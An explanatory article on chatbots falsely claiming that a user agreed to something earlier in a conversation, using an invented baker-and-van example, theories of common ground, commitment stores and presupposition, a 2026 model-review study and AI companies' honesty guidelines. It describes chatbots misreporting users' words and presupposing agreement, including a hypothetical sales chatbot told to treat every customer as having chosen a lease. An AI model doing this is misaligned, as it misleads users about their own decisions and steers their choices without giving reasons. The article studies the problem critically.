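# False claims of prior agreement in chatbot conversations

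## How a conversation comes to have settled points

A claim of prior agreement is a statement that the parties to a conversation settled, accepted or decided a point earlier in that conversation. People regularly make such claims, often correctly. Chatbots make them too, sometimes when no agreement took place. A chatbot may begin a reply with "as we've established" or "since you agreed" and then state a point nobody argued for. Few researchers have studied this behaviour directly, and the concepts for describing it come mostly from older work in philosophy, psychology and the formal study of argument on how two people come to settle a point.

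In an invented example, a baker asks a chatbot whether to lease or buy a delivery van. The chatbot answers that leasing may suit her. "Perhaps, but I'd want to see the five-year costs first," she writes, and in the same message she asks what insurance she would need. The chatbot replies, "Since we've established that leasing is the better choice, you will need..." and lists policies for leased vehicles.

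The insurance advice now depends on the baker leasing the van, but the conversation had not settled that point. The chatbot had only said "may", the baker had replied with a condition, and neither had mentioned costs.

### Common ground

The philosopher Robert Stalnaker's *Common Ground* (2002) defines when a point counts as settled. The common ground of a conversation is, roughly, what the parties take each other to accept for the purposes of that conversation. More fully, a proposition is common ground in a group if all of them accept it for those purposes, all believe that all accept it, all believe that all believe that all accept it, and so on without end. A private opinion therefore isn't enough. If the baker had quietly decided to lease before she typed a word, the claim that leasing is better would still not be common ground, because the acceptance has to be mutual and she had given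 no sign of hers.

Stalnaker also treats acceptance as broader than belief. In a case he discusses, Alice, at a party, refers to "the man drinking a martini". Bob knows that the glass holds Perrier, but he doesn't correct her because the drink doesn't matter to the conversation. For that conversation, it is common ground that the man is drinking a martini, even though Bob doesn't believe it. So the baker and the chatbot could settle that leasing is better without the baker believing it. She would only have to go along with it, but her one remark on the subject left the question open.

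A remark can change the common ground in more than one way. When Alice says something in front of Bob, it becomes common ground that she said it; Stalnaker observes that even the most closed-minded listener learns that much. On his account, as set out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pragmatics*, the content of her remark also becomes common ground when she asserts it and Bob accepts it. After the chatbot's first answer, it was common ground that the chatbot had spoken in favour of leasing, but not that leasing suited her, let alone that it was better than buying. "We discussed leasing, and one of us favoured it" is a true description of the van conversation, and its wording is close to that of the false one.

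The phrase "since we've established" carries a presupposition, something a sentence takes for granted instead of asserting. Stalnaker calls a context defective when the parties presuppose different things, and he points out that such a defect can go unnoticed by everyone. A listener who does notice can correct it. Linguists call it accommodation when the listener instead lets it pass so that the conversation can go on.

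### Evidence of acceptance

Stalnaker's definition leaves open how either party could tell what the other accepts. In *Grounding in Communication*, the psychologists Clark and Brennan (1991) describe how people find out, a process they call grounding. It has a presentation phase, in which one party puts an utterance forward for the other to consider, and an acceptance phase, in which the other gives evidence of having understood it. The speaker has not made a contribution until both phases are complete. In one recorded exchange, a man asks a woman whether she and her husband have a car; she says "have a car?", he says "yeah", and she says "no". On Clark and Brennan's reading, he had not succeeded in asking his question until she had cleared up what it was.

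A listener can give evidence of understanding by nodding or saying "uh huh", by continuing to pay attention, or by producing a fitting next turn, such as an answer to a question. The parties try to reach the belief that the listener has understood well enough for current purposes, rather than perfectly, and the standard rises when more depends on it. For example, people often repeat a telephone number digit by digit as they take it down, but they don't check gossip this carefully.

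"Acceptance" here means that the listener accepts that she has understood, not that she agrees. Clark and Brennan quote a speaker who asks, "Did you know mother had been drinking", and is told that mother had not been drinking at all. That reply is excellent evidence of understanding, even though it flatly denies what the speaker said. The baker's "Perhaps, but I'd want to see the five-year costs first" likewise fits what came before, which shows that she took in the suggestion about leasing, but she withholds agreement. Her question about insurance is even weaker evidence of agreement. A van needs insurance whether she leases or buys it, so moving on to that subject doesn't show which she has chosen.

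Typing provides less of this evidence, because the parties can't see each other nod or glance. Clark and Brennan note that even an "okay" is harder to give by keyboard than aloud, because the typist can't time it precisely and may interrupt. The parties then have to rely largely on the next turn, which is the form of evidence most open to misreading. But either party, or a third person, can reread typed words, and Clark and Brennan list this "reviewability" among the properties of letters and email. Chatbot conversations also have this property. The record, meaning the full text of what each party wrote, in order, normally survives the conversation, so anyone who doubts that the baker agreed to lease can read what she wrote.

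Some evidence suggests that language models do less of this work than people do. *Can LLMs Ground when they (Don't) Know* (Lachenmaier, Sieker and Zarrieß, 2025) cites a 2024 comparison by Shaikh and colleagues in which text from models was 77.5% less likely than human conversation to contain grounding acts, such as clarifying or follow-up questions. The models often presumed common ground instead. The comparison tested models that are now several generations old, and it did not measure false claims of agreement. Still, a chatbot that had asked the baker "Shall I assume you'll lease?" would not have needed to claim that the baker had already said so.

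### A list for each speaker

Common ground consists of beliefs about beliefs, so the idea is hard to apply to chatbots, because philosophers disagree about whether a program believes anything. The philosopher Charles Hamblin devised a more public way to track a conversation. In his dialogue games, each speaker has a commitment store, a running list of the propositions that the speaker has put forward or conceded. Others can hold the speaker to each of these commitments until the speaker withdraws it. Woods and Walton (1978), in *Arresting Circles in Formal Dialogues*, restate the rules and stress that Hamblin did not mean a commitment to be a belief. In this sense, a liar has commitments, and so does a chatbot, whether or not it believes anything.

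In the game that Woods and Walton examine, a speaker who asserts something adds it to their own list of commitments, and a speaker who declares "no commitment" to it removes it. An assertion also goes onto the hearer's list unless the hearer's next move denies it, disclaims commitment to it or asks "why?". A "why?" suspends the entry until the hearer accepts the reasons offered, openly or tacitly. The game has no separate move for conceding. A question such as "lease or buy?" commits the person asking to the view that one or the other is right, and commits the hearer too unless the hearer objects.

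Hamblin's rules allow roughly one move per turn, but the baker makes two or three in a single message. If her "Perhaps, but" counts as a challenge, like a polite "why?", the lists are as follows. An entry is added to the other party's list if that party's next message doesn't challenge it.

| After | Baker's list | Chatbot's list |
|---|---|---|
| Her opening question | The choice is between leasing and buying | Empty |
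| The chatbot's first answer | The choice is between leasing and buying | The choice is between leasing and buying; leasing may suit her |
| Her reply | The choice is between leasing and buying; she wants the five-year costs first | The choice is between leasing and buying; leasing may suit her |
| The chatbot's second answer | The choice is between leasing and buying; she wants the five-year costs first | The choice is between leasing and buying; leasing may suit her; she wants the five-year costs first; leasing is the better choice |

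The baker's list never includes "Leasing is the better choice," and the chatbot's own list didn't include it until the message that called it established. The chatbot was reporting as a joint conclusion something that neither party had yet said. Its final list is also inconsistent, since it contains both the baker's request for the costs and a verdict that makes the request pointless. Hamblin's rules permit that. He considered requiring each list to be consistent but rejected the idea, because it would assume that speakers can see every remote consequence of what they have said.

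"Perhaps" concedes at most what the chatbot had actually said, that leasing may suit her. Adding that to her list does not commit her to the stronger claim. Her change of subject does not count as tacit acceptance under Hamblin's rule either. The rule lets a challenger tacitly accept the reasons that the other side offers, but the chatbot had offered none.

The difference between "may suit" and "is better" is easier to see in a system whose lists record the strength of each claim. *Risk Agoras* (McBurney and Parsons, 2000) describes one designed for scientific debates about whether a chemical causes cancer. Each entry pairs a proposition with a grade, for instance from a scale that runs from "certain" through "confirmed", "probable" and "plausible" down to "open". The chatbot's first answer might be recorded as "leasing is better" with the grade "plausible", and its second as the same proposition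 with the grade "confirmed". Speakers may regrade their own entries at any time but have no way to regrade anyone else's. Accepting a claim is also an explicit move, available only after the proposer has shown the argument for it. By that standard, the baker could not yet have accepted the claim, because the chatbot never showed her the argument she had asked for, which was five years of costs.

These systems treat silence differently. Suppose the baker reads the chatbot's second answer, says nothing about leasing and asks what the insurance will cost. In McBurney and Parsons's system, her list of commitments stays the same. In Hamblin's game, the new assertion joins her list because she didn't challenge it. In a more recent design, *An Explanation-oriented Inquiry Dialogue Game for Expert Collaborative Recommendations* (2025), participants who consent to close the dialogue accept every statement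 they left unchallenged, and any of them can refuse consent. They know that rule when they close the discussion, whereas a baker asking about insurance hasn't agreed to any such rule. Even under Hamblin's rule, her silence could only make leasing a commitment from then on, so it wasn't on her list when the chatbot wrote "we've established".

Hamblin used such lists to explain fallacies, including arguing in a circle. One optional rule he devised against circular arguments requires an answer to "why?" to draw on statements already on both parties' lists. Settled points are therefore those a speaker may use in the next argument without defending them again. A speaker who falsely claims agreement treats a point as settled when only one party has put it forward.

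### What a chatbot has in place of the list

A few engineers have given chatbots commitment stores. For *Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Persuasive Dialogue*, Robinson, Williams and colleagues (2026) built a platform on which people and language models debate British politics under formal rules, and ran 192 debates on it. After each turn, a language model labels every sentence as a claim, a "why", a concession, a retraction, a reason or a question. A further step then updates the speaker's commitment store, adding what the speaker has claimed or conceded and removing what the speaker has retracted. Because people rarely repeat themselves word for word, a model also judges whether two differently worded commitments are the same. The debating model receives these commitments and the dialogue so far when it composes its next turn.

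The list is accurate only if the classifier sorts replies correctly. On this platform, a debate ends when a debater concedes the opponent's opening claim, so if the classifier mistook a "Perhaps, but" for that concession, the debate would end too early. The error would at least appear in a list that someone could inspect.

A standard chatbot has no component that tracks what the user and the model have agreed on. It has only the record of the conversation. Each time the user sends a message, the application assembles the conversation so far into one long text, usually with the developer's instructions at the top, and passes it all to the model. Labels in the text show whether the user, the model or the system wrote each passage. The model then generates its reply from this text, a small piece at a time. For the next reply, the application passes in the conversation again, now one exchange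 longer. Engineers often store intermediate calculations to save time, but these derive from the same text and don't add a separate record of who agreed to what.

Role labels show which party or turn each statement came from. In the van conversation, "leasing may suit you" carries the model's label, and "Perhaps, but" carries the user's. The labels don't show the status of a statement, such as that the baker questioned the suggestion or that her request for costs is still open. The model has to work that out from her wording every time it generates a reply, and it may interpret the wording differently each time. Some models write out their reasoning before they answer, and that reasoning may include a note of what the user has accepted. But the note is also generated text, and no rule governs it in the way that rules govern Hamblin's lists.

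The input for each new reply includes the model's own earlier replies. Once the chatbot has written "we've established that leasing is the better choice", that sentence stays in the input, labeled as the model's, a few lines below the message in which the baker asked for the costs. A careful reader of the whole text could still see that the baker's message doesn't support the chatbot's claim.

That remedy requires the full text of the conversation. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. When a conversation exceeds that limit, the application has to leave something out. It may drop the oldest turns, or it may have a model summarize them, which engineers call compaction. Some products also keep notes from one conversation to the next. In any of these cases, the model may not have the baker's actual words, and if a summary says she chose to lease,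 the model may have no text that contradicts it.

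## What counts as a false claim of prior agreement

"Since we've established that leasing is the better choice" has four parts: a reference to an earlier point in the conversation, a proposition (leasing is better), the parties who accepted it ("we"), and its status ("established"). A claim of prior agreement is false when the record doesn't support one or more of these parts.

The status can be weak or strong. From weakest to strongest, people can mention a point, propose it as a view or a plan, concede it (accept it from the other party, if only for the sake of the conversation), or decide it (make it the basis for what they do next). A claim can therefore be true at one strength and false at another. In the van conversation, "I suggested leasing" is true, but "we settled on leasing" is false.

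Some of the parts may be implicit. "The lease you chose" has no verb such as "agreed", but it still refers to an earlier choice by the baker. "It's settled that" doesn't name anyone, but she will usually take it to include her. If the chatbot had only listed policies for leased vans, without mentioning a decision by her, it would have made an assumption, perhaps a bad one, but not a claim about the conversation.

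The van conversation needs only small changes to produce each kind of false claim.

| Kind | What the conversation contains | What the chatbot writes later |
|---|---|---|
| Invented | Nobody has mentioned electric vans | "As we agreed, you're going electric, so..." |
| Upgraded | The baker: "Perhaps, but I'd want to see the five-year costs first" | "Since we've established that leasing is the better choice..." |
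| Distorted in content | The baker: "I'll lease for a year, until I know how many deliveries I have" | "Since you've ruled out ever buying..." |
| Assigned to the wrong party | The chatbot recommends a three-year term; the baker doesn't respond to it | "For the three-year term you asked for..." |
| Withdrawn since | The baker: "Fine, I'll lease"; later, "Hold off on that, my cousin may sell me his van" | "Since you've decided to lease..." |

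One sentence can belong to several kinds. "The three-year term you asked for" attributes the chatbot's suggestion to the baker and also turns a proposal into a request. Invention and distortion can be hard to tell apart, and the practical test is whether anyone can point to a message that the chatbot is reporting badly. Such a message exists for "ruled out ever buying" but not for "going electric". Whether a claim about a withdrawn point is false often depends on its tense. After the baker asks the chatbot to hold off, "you said earlier that you'd lease" is still true, but "you've decided to lease" no longer is.

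### Hard cases

Suppose the chatbot recommends a three-year term, the baker asks about insurance instead, and the chatbot later writes "we agreed on three years". It makes more sense to treat an unanswered proposal as still a proposal, so the claim is false. Under Hamblin's rule, her silence would commit her to three years, but a chatbot's reply may contain a dozen suggestions, and a user who answered one would be committing herself to the other eleven. If the chatbot instead announces a rule of its own, such as "I'll assume three years unless you tell me otherwise", and she carries on, then "we've been working on three years" is a fair description, but "you chose three years" is not.

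A point that follows from something the user did concede is harder to classify. *Wrenching from Context* (Walton and Macagno, 2009) divides a speaker's commitments into a light side and a dark side. The light side contains what the speaker has openly said and whatever follows directly from it. The dark side contains what the speaker's position presupposes or implies but nobody has stated, along with commitments from earlier conversations on the same subject. If the baker mentions that she has $2,000 and won't borrow, she can't buy a new van, so leasing looks like a dark-side commitment.

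She hasn't agreed to lease, though. She might buy an old van, do without one, or reconsider the loan once she sees what her budget implies. Walton and Macagno allow for this, since a speaker who finds that a new statement clashes with a hidden commitment may clarify what she meant or take something back. A chatbot that says "On that budget you'd have to lease" lets her see the inference and dispute it, while one that says "As you agreed, you'll lease" credits her with an inference she never made. Very short steps are harmless, so if she writes "I'll lease the white one", nobody could object to "since you're leasing".

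Mathematicians write "as we have shown" in proofs they wrote alone. The "we" is a courtesy to the reader, and the phrase means only that the argument appears earlier in the text. A chatbot that has written a whole proof by itself can use the phrase correctly if the argument is there. If the argument is missing, the phrase is false, but it still isn't a claim that the user agreed to anything. The convention doesn't carry over to advice. When the chatbot tells the baker "as we've shown, leasing costs less", the decision is hers, and she'll reasonably take "we" to include her.

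Users also let the chatbot make decisions. If the baker writes "You pick the insurer" and the chatbot picks one and names it, that point is decided, even though she never approved the particular choice. The chatbot can then refer to "the insurer we settled on", but not "the insurer you chose", because she didn't choose it. Permission to pick an insurer doesn't extend to picking the level of cover, let alone the lease. And if the chatbot never told her which insurer it had picked, it can't say "we settled on" one, because the conversation contains no record of the choice.

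Some summaries are fair except for one word that is too strong. The baker writes "I'm leaning towards leasing", and the chatbot reports that she prefers leasing, which adds a little certainty. Walton and Macagno discuss two quotations that suggest where to draw the line. When President Lyndon Johnson signed a health research bill in 1965, he quoted Thomas Jefferson's remark that the care of human life and happiness is the only legitimate object of good government. He left out the words "and not their destruction", which Jefferson had included because he was talking about keeping the peace. Walton and Macagno hesitate to call this a fallacy, because the distortion isn't very serious. They judge American media more harshly for quoting Jacques Chirac in 2003 as saying that France would vote no on Iraq "regardless of the circumstances". The quotation left out the next words, "this evening", which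 made his position that evening look like a fixed policy.

Both quotations lost only a few words, but only Chirac's would have misled readers about what he would do. By the same test, "you prefer leasing" is harmless if the chatbot then compares insurance for leased and purchased vans. If it lists only lease policies, its advice depends on the certainty it added, and the claim counts as false. The definition therefore depends partly on the purpose at hand, much as Clark and Brennan's standard for understanding does.

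### Neighbouring errors

A chatbot that invents a tax rule for leased vans makes a factual error about the world, which engineers call hallucination. Catching that error requires looking outside the conversation, whereas the transcript is enough to expose a false claim of agreement. Such a claim can be false even when the idea the person supposedly agreed with is true. For example, leasing a van may be the better choice for a baker, but a chatbot that says she already agreed to it is wrong if she hadn't.

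Sycophancy is a model's tendency to side with the user at the expense of accuracy. A sycophantic model usually moves towards the user's view, whereas a model that falsely says "we've established" attributes its own view to the user. A chatbot can do both at once. If the baker is leaning towards leasing and the chatbot writes "as you rightly concluded", it flatters her and overstates how settled her view is.

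Self-contradiction is also different from a false claim of agreement. A chatbot that recommends leasing in one message and buying in the next contradicts itself without mentioning any agreement. A chatbot can also falsely claim agreement without contradicting itself. If it had firmly recommended leasing from the start, "we've established that leasing is better" would be consistent with its own messages and misreport only the user's.

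The straw man is the closest relative, because it also misreports the other party. In an example that Walton and Macagno use, Fred says that poverty is one factor that causes crime, and Alice tells him he's wrong to claim that all poor people are criminals. On their account, a straw man must both misrepresent the other person's view and use the misrepresentation to try to refute them. The chatbot uses the baker's supposed view to support its own advice rather than to refute her, which is closer to what Walton and Macagno call a pro-strategy. In their example, conservatives accused the liberal Arthur Schlesinger of socialism, and he answered with statements by Winston Churchill and a Republican senator in favour of welfare measures. His critics then had to disagree with people on their own side. The chatbot puts the baker in a similar position when it says "since you agreed", although Schlesinger's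 quotations were real.

Walton and Macagno describe the fallacy in their title as "unfairly attributing a commitment to another party that he never held". That description fits a false claim of agreement well, but they use the name only for cases in which the speaker keeps the other party's words and changes the context. A chatbot does this if the baker writes "Leasing would be ideal if I only needed the van for a year" and it later reminds her that she called leasing "ideal". More often chatbots paraphrase, as people usually do when they set up a straw man. The typical false claim of agreement therefore uses the straw man's method for the pro-strategy's purpose, so neither name quite fits it.

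Walton and Macagno observe that a quotation is treated as correct until someone shows otherwise, and that the person quoted has to do this. Their cases involve politicians, reviewers and newspapers, and they settle them by recovering the surrounding text. In a conversation with a chatbot, a user who came for insurance advice would have to go back and find that text.

### Bensen's study of altered records

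*Trace Mutation in Human-LLM Dialogue* (Bensen, 2026) describes a closely related problem, in which a chatbot restates part of an earlier conversation, changes its meaning and presents the result as a faithful account. Bensen, an independent researcher, calls this a "trace mutation". A "trace" is any piece of the record that someone may later refer to.

He distinguishes two types. In utterance effacement, the model misreports what the user said. In genitive dissociation, something the model wrote or helped to write is no longer attributed to it, and may be attributed to the user or to nobody. These correspond roughly to "distorted in content" and "assigned to the wrong party" in the table above. Pure invention falls outside his scheme because he defines a mutation as a change to existing text.

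Bensen illustrates utterance effacement with an invented exchange in which a user writes, "I absolutely do not want to get back into specs," and the model replies that the user wants to dig into the specs again and that this is a great move. His real example comes from a frustrating coding session of his own. He told the model that in some better future "we will build back into the framework and unify it", but that today he needed to get out of an unproductive loop. The model answered, "That's the right call today," and offered an escape plan that included "no 'later we'll unify'". Bensen reads this as the model turning a firm commitment, which he had only postponed, into something to avoid. If he had missed the change, later work could have gone ahead as though he had abandoned the unification.

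The transcript for genitive dissociation comes from a long session in which Bensen and a model had developed a document together. He asked, "are we really sneaking a different section into methodology?" The model answered that "you've been sneaking theoretical content into a methods section". Bensen accepts that the misplaced material was joint work, so the model was partly right. He argues that it erred by leaving itself out just when the question of responsibility came up. But one pronoun is weak evidence for a loss of authorship, because a chatbot might easily write "you" to the person whose document it is helping to edit.

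Bensen argues that people find such changes hard to repair. Ordinarily, when a reply shows that the listener has misunderstood, the speaker can correct it in the next turn. Here the reply presents the altered version as already agreed, so the user has to notice the change and then reopen the point.

Bensen also tested whether other models would notice the reversal in the coding exchange. After ten exploratory chats, he wrote a script called TraceProbe and ran it in 40 sessions across 10 model families, including versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini, Llama and Qwen. The script told each model that it was a rater in a study of interaction quality and showed it the exchange. Bensen then judged whether the model had noticed that something was wrong, found the two passages involved and correctly described what happened to the meaning. When it hadn't, the script asked increasingly pointed questions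 and finally gave the answer.

In 16 of the 40 sessions, the model found some fault on first reading, but it never identified the reversal. Some criticisms were that the reply contained no plan or should have asked more questions. Another concerned the user's colloquial language, with a suggestion that the human might have been trained on different text. Half of the first responses didn't discuss the plan to unify later. Once the questioning began, models found the right pair of passages by themselves in 11 sessions and only after the script pointed to them in 21. In the other 8, they never fully identified them. The questioning took 3.5 turns on average but varied widely, averaging one turn for Claude Opus over three sessions and nearly six for Qwen 2.5 over four.

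Bensen acknowledges that these results are preliminary. He used a single test item from his own work, scored every answer himself without a second rater, and reworded the prompts partway through because the first sessions went so badly. The appendix also credits Claude Sonnet 4.6 with a "baseline identification" of the problem. This seems to conflict with the statement that every model in every session needed help, unless the identification comes from the exploratory chats. The models, which include GPT-4o and Llama 3, are older than those now in use.

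The scoring also depends on how Bensen read the exchange. "No 'later we'll unify'" may describe only that day's plan, and he had asked to keep unification out of that day's work. Many of the models read the phrase in much this way, as a warning against procrastination, and Bensen counted that as missing the reversal. The score of zero out of 40 may therefore partly reflect disagreement with Bensen, the only scorer. An item like his made-up one about the specs, where nobody could dispute the reversal, would have been a better test.

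Bensen suggests that the model went wrong because the heated language about today drew its processing away from the calmer clause about the future. Many of the tested models gave similar explanations when he asked them for a cause, and he takes this as support. But by then the script had led them to the answer or told them what it was, and a model's account of why another model went wrong is only a guess.

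Even at face value, the sessions measure how well a model reviews someone else's conversation without being asked to compare the reply with the earlier message, not how often chatbots alter what users said. The study is useful here mainly for its two transcripts, which show that real chatbots produce restatements close to two of the kinds in the table, though neither transcript contains an outright "we agreed".

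### Lie, error or manipulation

A claim of prior agreement is false if there is no such agreement in the record, whatever led the model to write it. To call it a lie, we would also have to know what the model was doing, which is much harder to establish.

*Claude's Constitution*, which sets out the values and conduct Anthropic wants from its Claude models, says that Claude should sincerely assert only what it believes to be true. By that standard, "as you agreed" is a lie if the model believes, in whatever sense a model can believe anything, that the user did not agree. Usually nobody can tell what the model believed. The best evidence would come from a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. If the reasoning notes that the baker is undecided and the reply begins "since you've decided", the model had the right information and wrote the opposite. Anthropic has a separate rule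 that Claude's final response shouldn't contradict its completed reasoning.

The phrase "since we've established" presupposes an agreement without asserting it, so a rule about assertions doesn't quite cover it. Anthropic addresses misleading framing separately, saying that Claude should never try to create false impressions, including through "technically true statements, deceptive framing, selective emphasis, misleading implicature". The word "try" still implies intent, so a model that had simply misread the conversation wouldn't be breaking this rule.

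The standard Anthropic calls calibration best fits a careless error. Claude's confidence should follow the evidence, and it shouldn't convey more certainty than it has. The baker's messages are the evidence of what she agreed to. A chatbot that tells her "you agreed" with no message to support it has overstated its evidence, whether or not it intended to. This standard is also the easiest to apply, because no one has to work out what the model intended.

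Anthropic defines manipulation as an attempt to influence someone's beliefs or actions by illegitimate means that bypass their rational agency. A false claim of agreement could easily have that effect, since it gives the baker no reason to lease and only tells her that she has already accepted the idea. Manipulation also requires an attempt, and sometimes a person has made one, as when a leasing company instructs its sales chatbot to write as though every customer had already chosen a lease. That company is manipulating its customers, and Anthropic doesn't allow businesses that build on Claude to have it give users false information that could deceive them. But if the baker asks the chatbot to play a pushy salesman so that she can practise saying no, it deceives nobody by saying "as we agreed". Anthropic exempts such performative assertions, which both sides know aren't the speaker's own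 view.

OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec, its public description of how it wants its models to behave. The company released the current version on October 29, 2026. According to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, the company reorganized the document around five values. One is honesty and transparency, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes as being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about. A claim that the user agreed is a claim to know something about the user, so it plausibly falls under this value.

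The new version also has guidance, quoted by the blogger thezvi in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, on users who might choose differently on reflection. The model may help them think it over, but it shouldn't treat its prediction of their eventual choice as "a decision the user has already made". OpenAI's concern there is paternalism, meaning a model that acts on what it thinks people really want, but the passage also fits the van conversation. The chatbot may have been right that the baker would end up leasing, but it wrote as though she had already chosen.

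Two of OpenAI's examples show how a model can use earlier remarks without overstating them. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) reports that a model comparing job offers may rely on priorities the user mentioned before, such as predictable hours, if it makes those assumptions visible and lets the user correct them. In the other example, which thezvi reproduces, a user asks for pad thai, and an old order to another restaurant mentions a severe peanut allergy. In the approved reply, the model tells the user where the allergy came up and asks whether to add a note to the new order. OpenAI marks the reply as bad if the model adds the note without asking.

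Anthropic warns that Claude's behaviour might not always reflect the constitution's ideals. According to Infobae, OpenAI also admits that its models don't yet fully reflect the Spec.

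## Why the wording is easy to accept

The baker can correct the chatbot's claim by replying, "No, we haven't established that." The claim becomes a working premise only if she doesn't object. Several things make her less likely to object than she should be, starting with the grammar of "since".

### The denial test

Linguists roughly test for presuppositions by negating a sentence and checking what it still implies. "Sam regrets voting for Nader" and "Sam does not regret voting for Nader" contradict each other, but anyone who hears either one will gather that Sam voted for Nader.

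Denying each sentence shows the difference between two similar wordings. "We've established that leasing is better" directly asserts something about the conversation, and its denial, "It is not the case that we've established that leasing is better", rejects the whole claim. "Since we've established that leasing is better, buy lease insurance" is advice about insurance, and the user can reject it ("No, that's too expensive") without addressing the claim about the past. "As we've established" falls between the two.

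| What the chatbot writes | What a plain "no" rejects | What the "no" leaves standing |
|---|---|---|
| "We've established that leasing is better." | That they established it | No claim of agreement |
| "As we've established, leasing is better." | That leasing is better | That they had agreed it was |
| "Since we've established that leasing is better, you need lease insurance." | That she needs lease insurance | That leasing is better, and that they had agreed it was |

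Stalnaker calls the test rough and suspects that linguists' intuitions about presupposition cover several different things. He prefers to ask what speakers normally take for granted when they use a sentence. Both approaches lead to the same result for "since we've established".

### How a presupposition gets in

The philosopher David Lewis gave accommodation its name. His rule, in *Scorekeeping in a Language Game* (1979), is that when someone says something that needs a presupposition not yet in place, the presupposition comes into existence at that moment, within certain limits and provided nobody objects. This is why "All Fred's children are asleep, and Fred has children" sounds odd. The first half has already established that Fred has children, so the second half adds nothing.

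The "score" of a conversation, which includes what the parties presuppose, tends to shift so that whatever people say counts as correct play. Lewis contrasts this with baseball, where a batter who walks to first base after three balls instead of the required four has broken the rules, and the count stays at three. The remark "Since we've established that leasing is better" is correct play only if that point is settled, so it becomes settled if the baker doesn't object.

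Lewis's rule, like Hamblin's, can't change the past. In another of Lewis's examples, a master tells a slave what is permitted, and what is permitted changes to make the master's statement true. Neither the baker nor the chatbot has that kind of authority over what the baker wrote ten minutes earlier.

Stalnaker explains why accommodation is usually sensible. Alice excuses herself from a meeting by telling Bob, "I have to pick up my sister at the airport." Bob didn't know she had a sister, but both can now tell that she is treating this as shared information. Bob assumes Alice knows whether she has a sister, so he believes it too, and it does become common ground. Alice has informed Bob that she has a sister without asserting it, and nobody has pretended or been deceived.

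Some information is too important to mention as if it were already known. Stalnaker borrows an example from the linguist Kai von Fintel, in which a daughter tells her father she forgot to mention that she and her fiancé are moving to Seattle. The father can work out that she is engaged, but he would probably have liked to discuss it. Stalnaker suggests that she may be inviting him to pretend that the engagement is old news. A five-year decision about a van is more like the engagement than like having a sister, because it is too important to mention only in passing.

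### The argument and its first weak point

Put together, these accounts yield an argument for why a false claim of agreement can succeed.

1. "Since we've established p" takes for granted both p and the parties' acceptance of p.
2. Hearers accommodate what a speaker takes for granted unless they object.
3. Objecting costs more than disputing an assertion, because the hearer has to reopen a point and question the other party's account of the past.
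4. So p can begin to guide the conversation without anyone having given a reason for it.

The word "since" puts a claim of agreement in the background, but in some sentences the agreement is the main point. When the chatbot writes only "We've established that leasing is better", the baker can deny the agreement directly. Even "since we've established" states the claim explicitly. *Presuppositional Fallacies* (Macagno, 2023) distinguishes putting something in the background from leaving it implicit, and this phrase only puts the agreement in the background. "The lease you chose" is easier to read past because it contains no word such as "agreed" or "established" that she might notice.

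Macagno also treats a presupposition as an attempt to add to the hearer's commitments. Whether the attempt succeeds depends partly on the kind of conversation and the relationship between speaker and hearer.

### The hearer was there

Accommodation made sense for Bob because he had to rely on Alice for news of her sister. That reasoning seems to fail for the baker, who wrote her own messages and so doesn't need the chatbot to tell her what she agreed to. This is the most serious objection to the argument.

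Macagno gives an example similar to the baker's, in which someone asks, "Is the king in his countinghouse?" when the man on the throne is a usurper whom the hearer has publicly refused to recognize. Macagno analyses presupposing as reasoning by default, in which a speaker may presume that the hearer accepts something unless there is evidence to the contrary. The hearer's public refusal is such evidence, and the speaker has ignored it. The baker's reply, "Perhaps, but I'd want to see the five-year costs first", is the same sort of evidence. In an earlier paper, *A dialectical approach to presupposition*, Macagno (2018) proposed that hearers can repair such a conflict by comparing the presumptions on each side and replacing the weaker one. The baker would then weigh the chatbot's general reliability against her memory of what she wrote, and she ought to trust her memory.

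The baker may not check the claim against her memory. *Recalling presupposed information* (Masia et al., 2023) argues that presupposed material doesn't attract attention or prompt analysis, and cites von Fintel's view that hearers take a presupposition to be satisfied instead of checking. Memory is also fallible. In experiments on choice blindness, people have failed to notice when someone misreported their choices to them. The baker may also have skimmed the long answer in which the chatbot first suggested leasing, so she has only a vague idea of what she was replying to.

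The baker might also notice the error and ignore it. Bob didn't correct "the man drinking a martini" because that would have been a distraction, and the baker could stay quiet for the same reason if she wants to know about insurance. But the martini only served to point out a man across the room, so Bob could learn something true about him whatever was in the glass, whereas the baker's list of policies is useful only if she leases.

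Another objection is that hearers can't accommodate some words, such as "too", without the right earlier context. "Tonight Sam is having dinner in New York too" sounds wrong if nothing has been said before it, even though everyone knows that other people are having dinner in New York. Stalnaker, who takes the example from Saul Kripke, explains that "too" must refer to something already brought up in the conversation, and hearers who can't find it can't supply it. "As we've established" also refers to something earlier, so accommodation should fail if hearers look for the earlier exchange and don't find one. But the baker will find one, since she and the chatbot did discuss leasing. She should more easily catch a claim about something they never discussed, such as "as we agreed, you're going electric".

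### What an objection costs

Macagno argues that a hearer who rejects a presupposition has to interrupt the conversation and start another one about whether the presupposed point is acceptable. In some settings the hearer must also give reasons. This shifts the burden of proof from the speaker to the hearer. An ancient puzzle shows how awkward this can be by asking a man whether he has lost his horns. If he answers yes, he implies that he used to have horns, and if he answers no, he implies that he still has them.

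The puzzle works best where the rules allow only those two answers, as in some interrogations. A chat window lets the baker type anything, so if the chatbot asks, "Since you're leasing, do you want basic or full cover?", she can reply that she isn't leasing yet. She couldn't give that answer if her only options were two buttons marked "Basic" and "Full".

Macagno also compares how hard it is for a speaker to retract a presupposition (the burden of retraction) with how hard it is for a hearer to reject it (the burden of rejection). When the words themselves fix the presupposition, the speaker can hardly disown it, and the hearer needs only to give a reason for rejecting it. Someone who begins "After the performance was over", for example, can't then deny implying there was a performance. When the presupposition is vaguer, the speaker can claim to have meant something else, and the hearer must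 first defend their reading of the words.

By this measure, "since we've established" is one of the fairer wordings. The chatbot can't plausibly say it didn't mean to suggest an agreement, and the baker can dispute the claim by quoting her own message. If the chatbot had written "Given where we've got to, here are some lease policies", she would first have to argue about what "where we've got to" meant.

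A misquotation is harder to challenge when the speaker presupposes it. Macagno's example is a tweet by Matteo Salvini, then Italy's interior minister, who asked where it was written that he had to take four billion euros from Italians' pockets because an EU commissioner had told him to. The commissioner had said that Italy must keep to its obligations, in particular by reducing its deficit. Salvini's question is about whether he has to obey, so anyone who answers it leaves the misquotation unchallenged.

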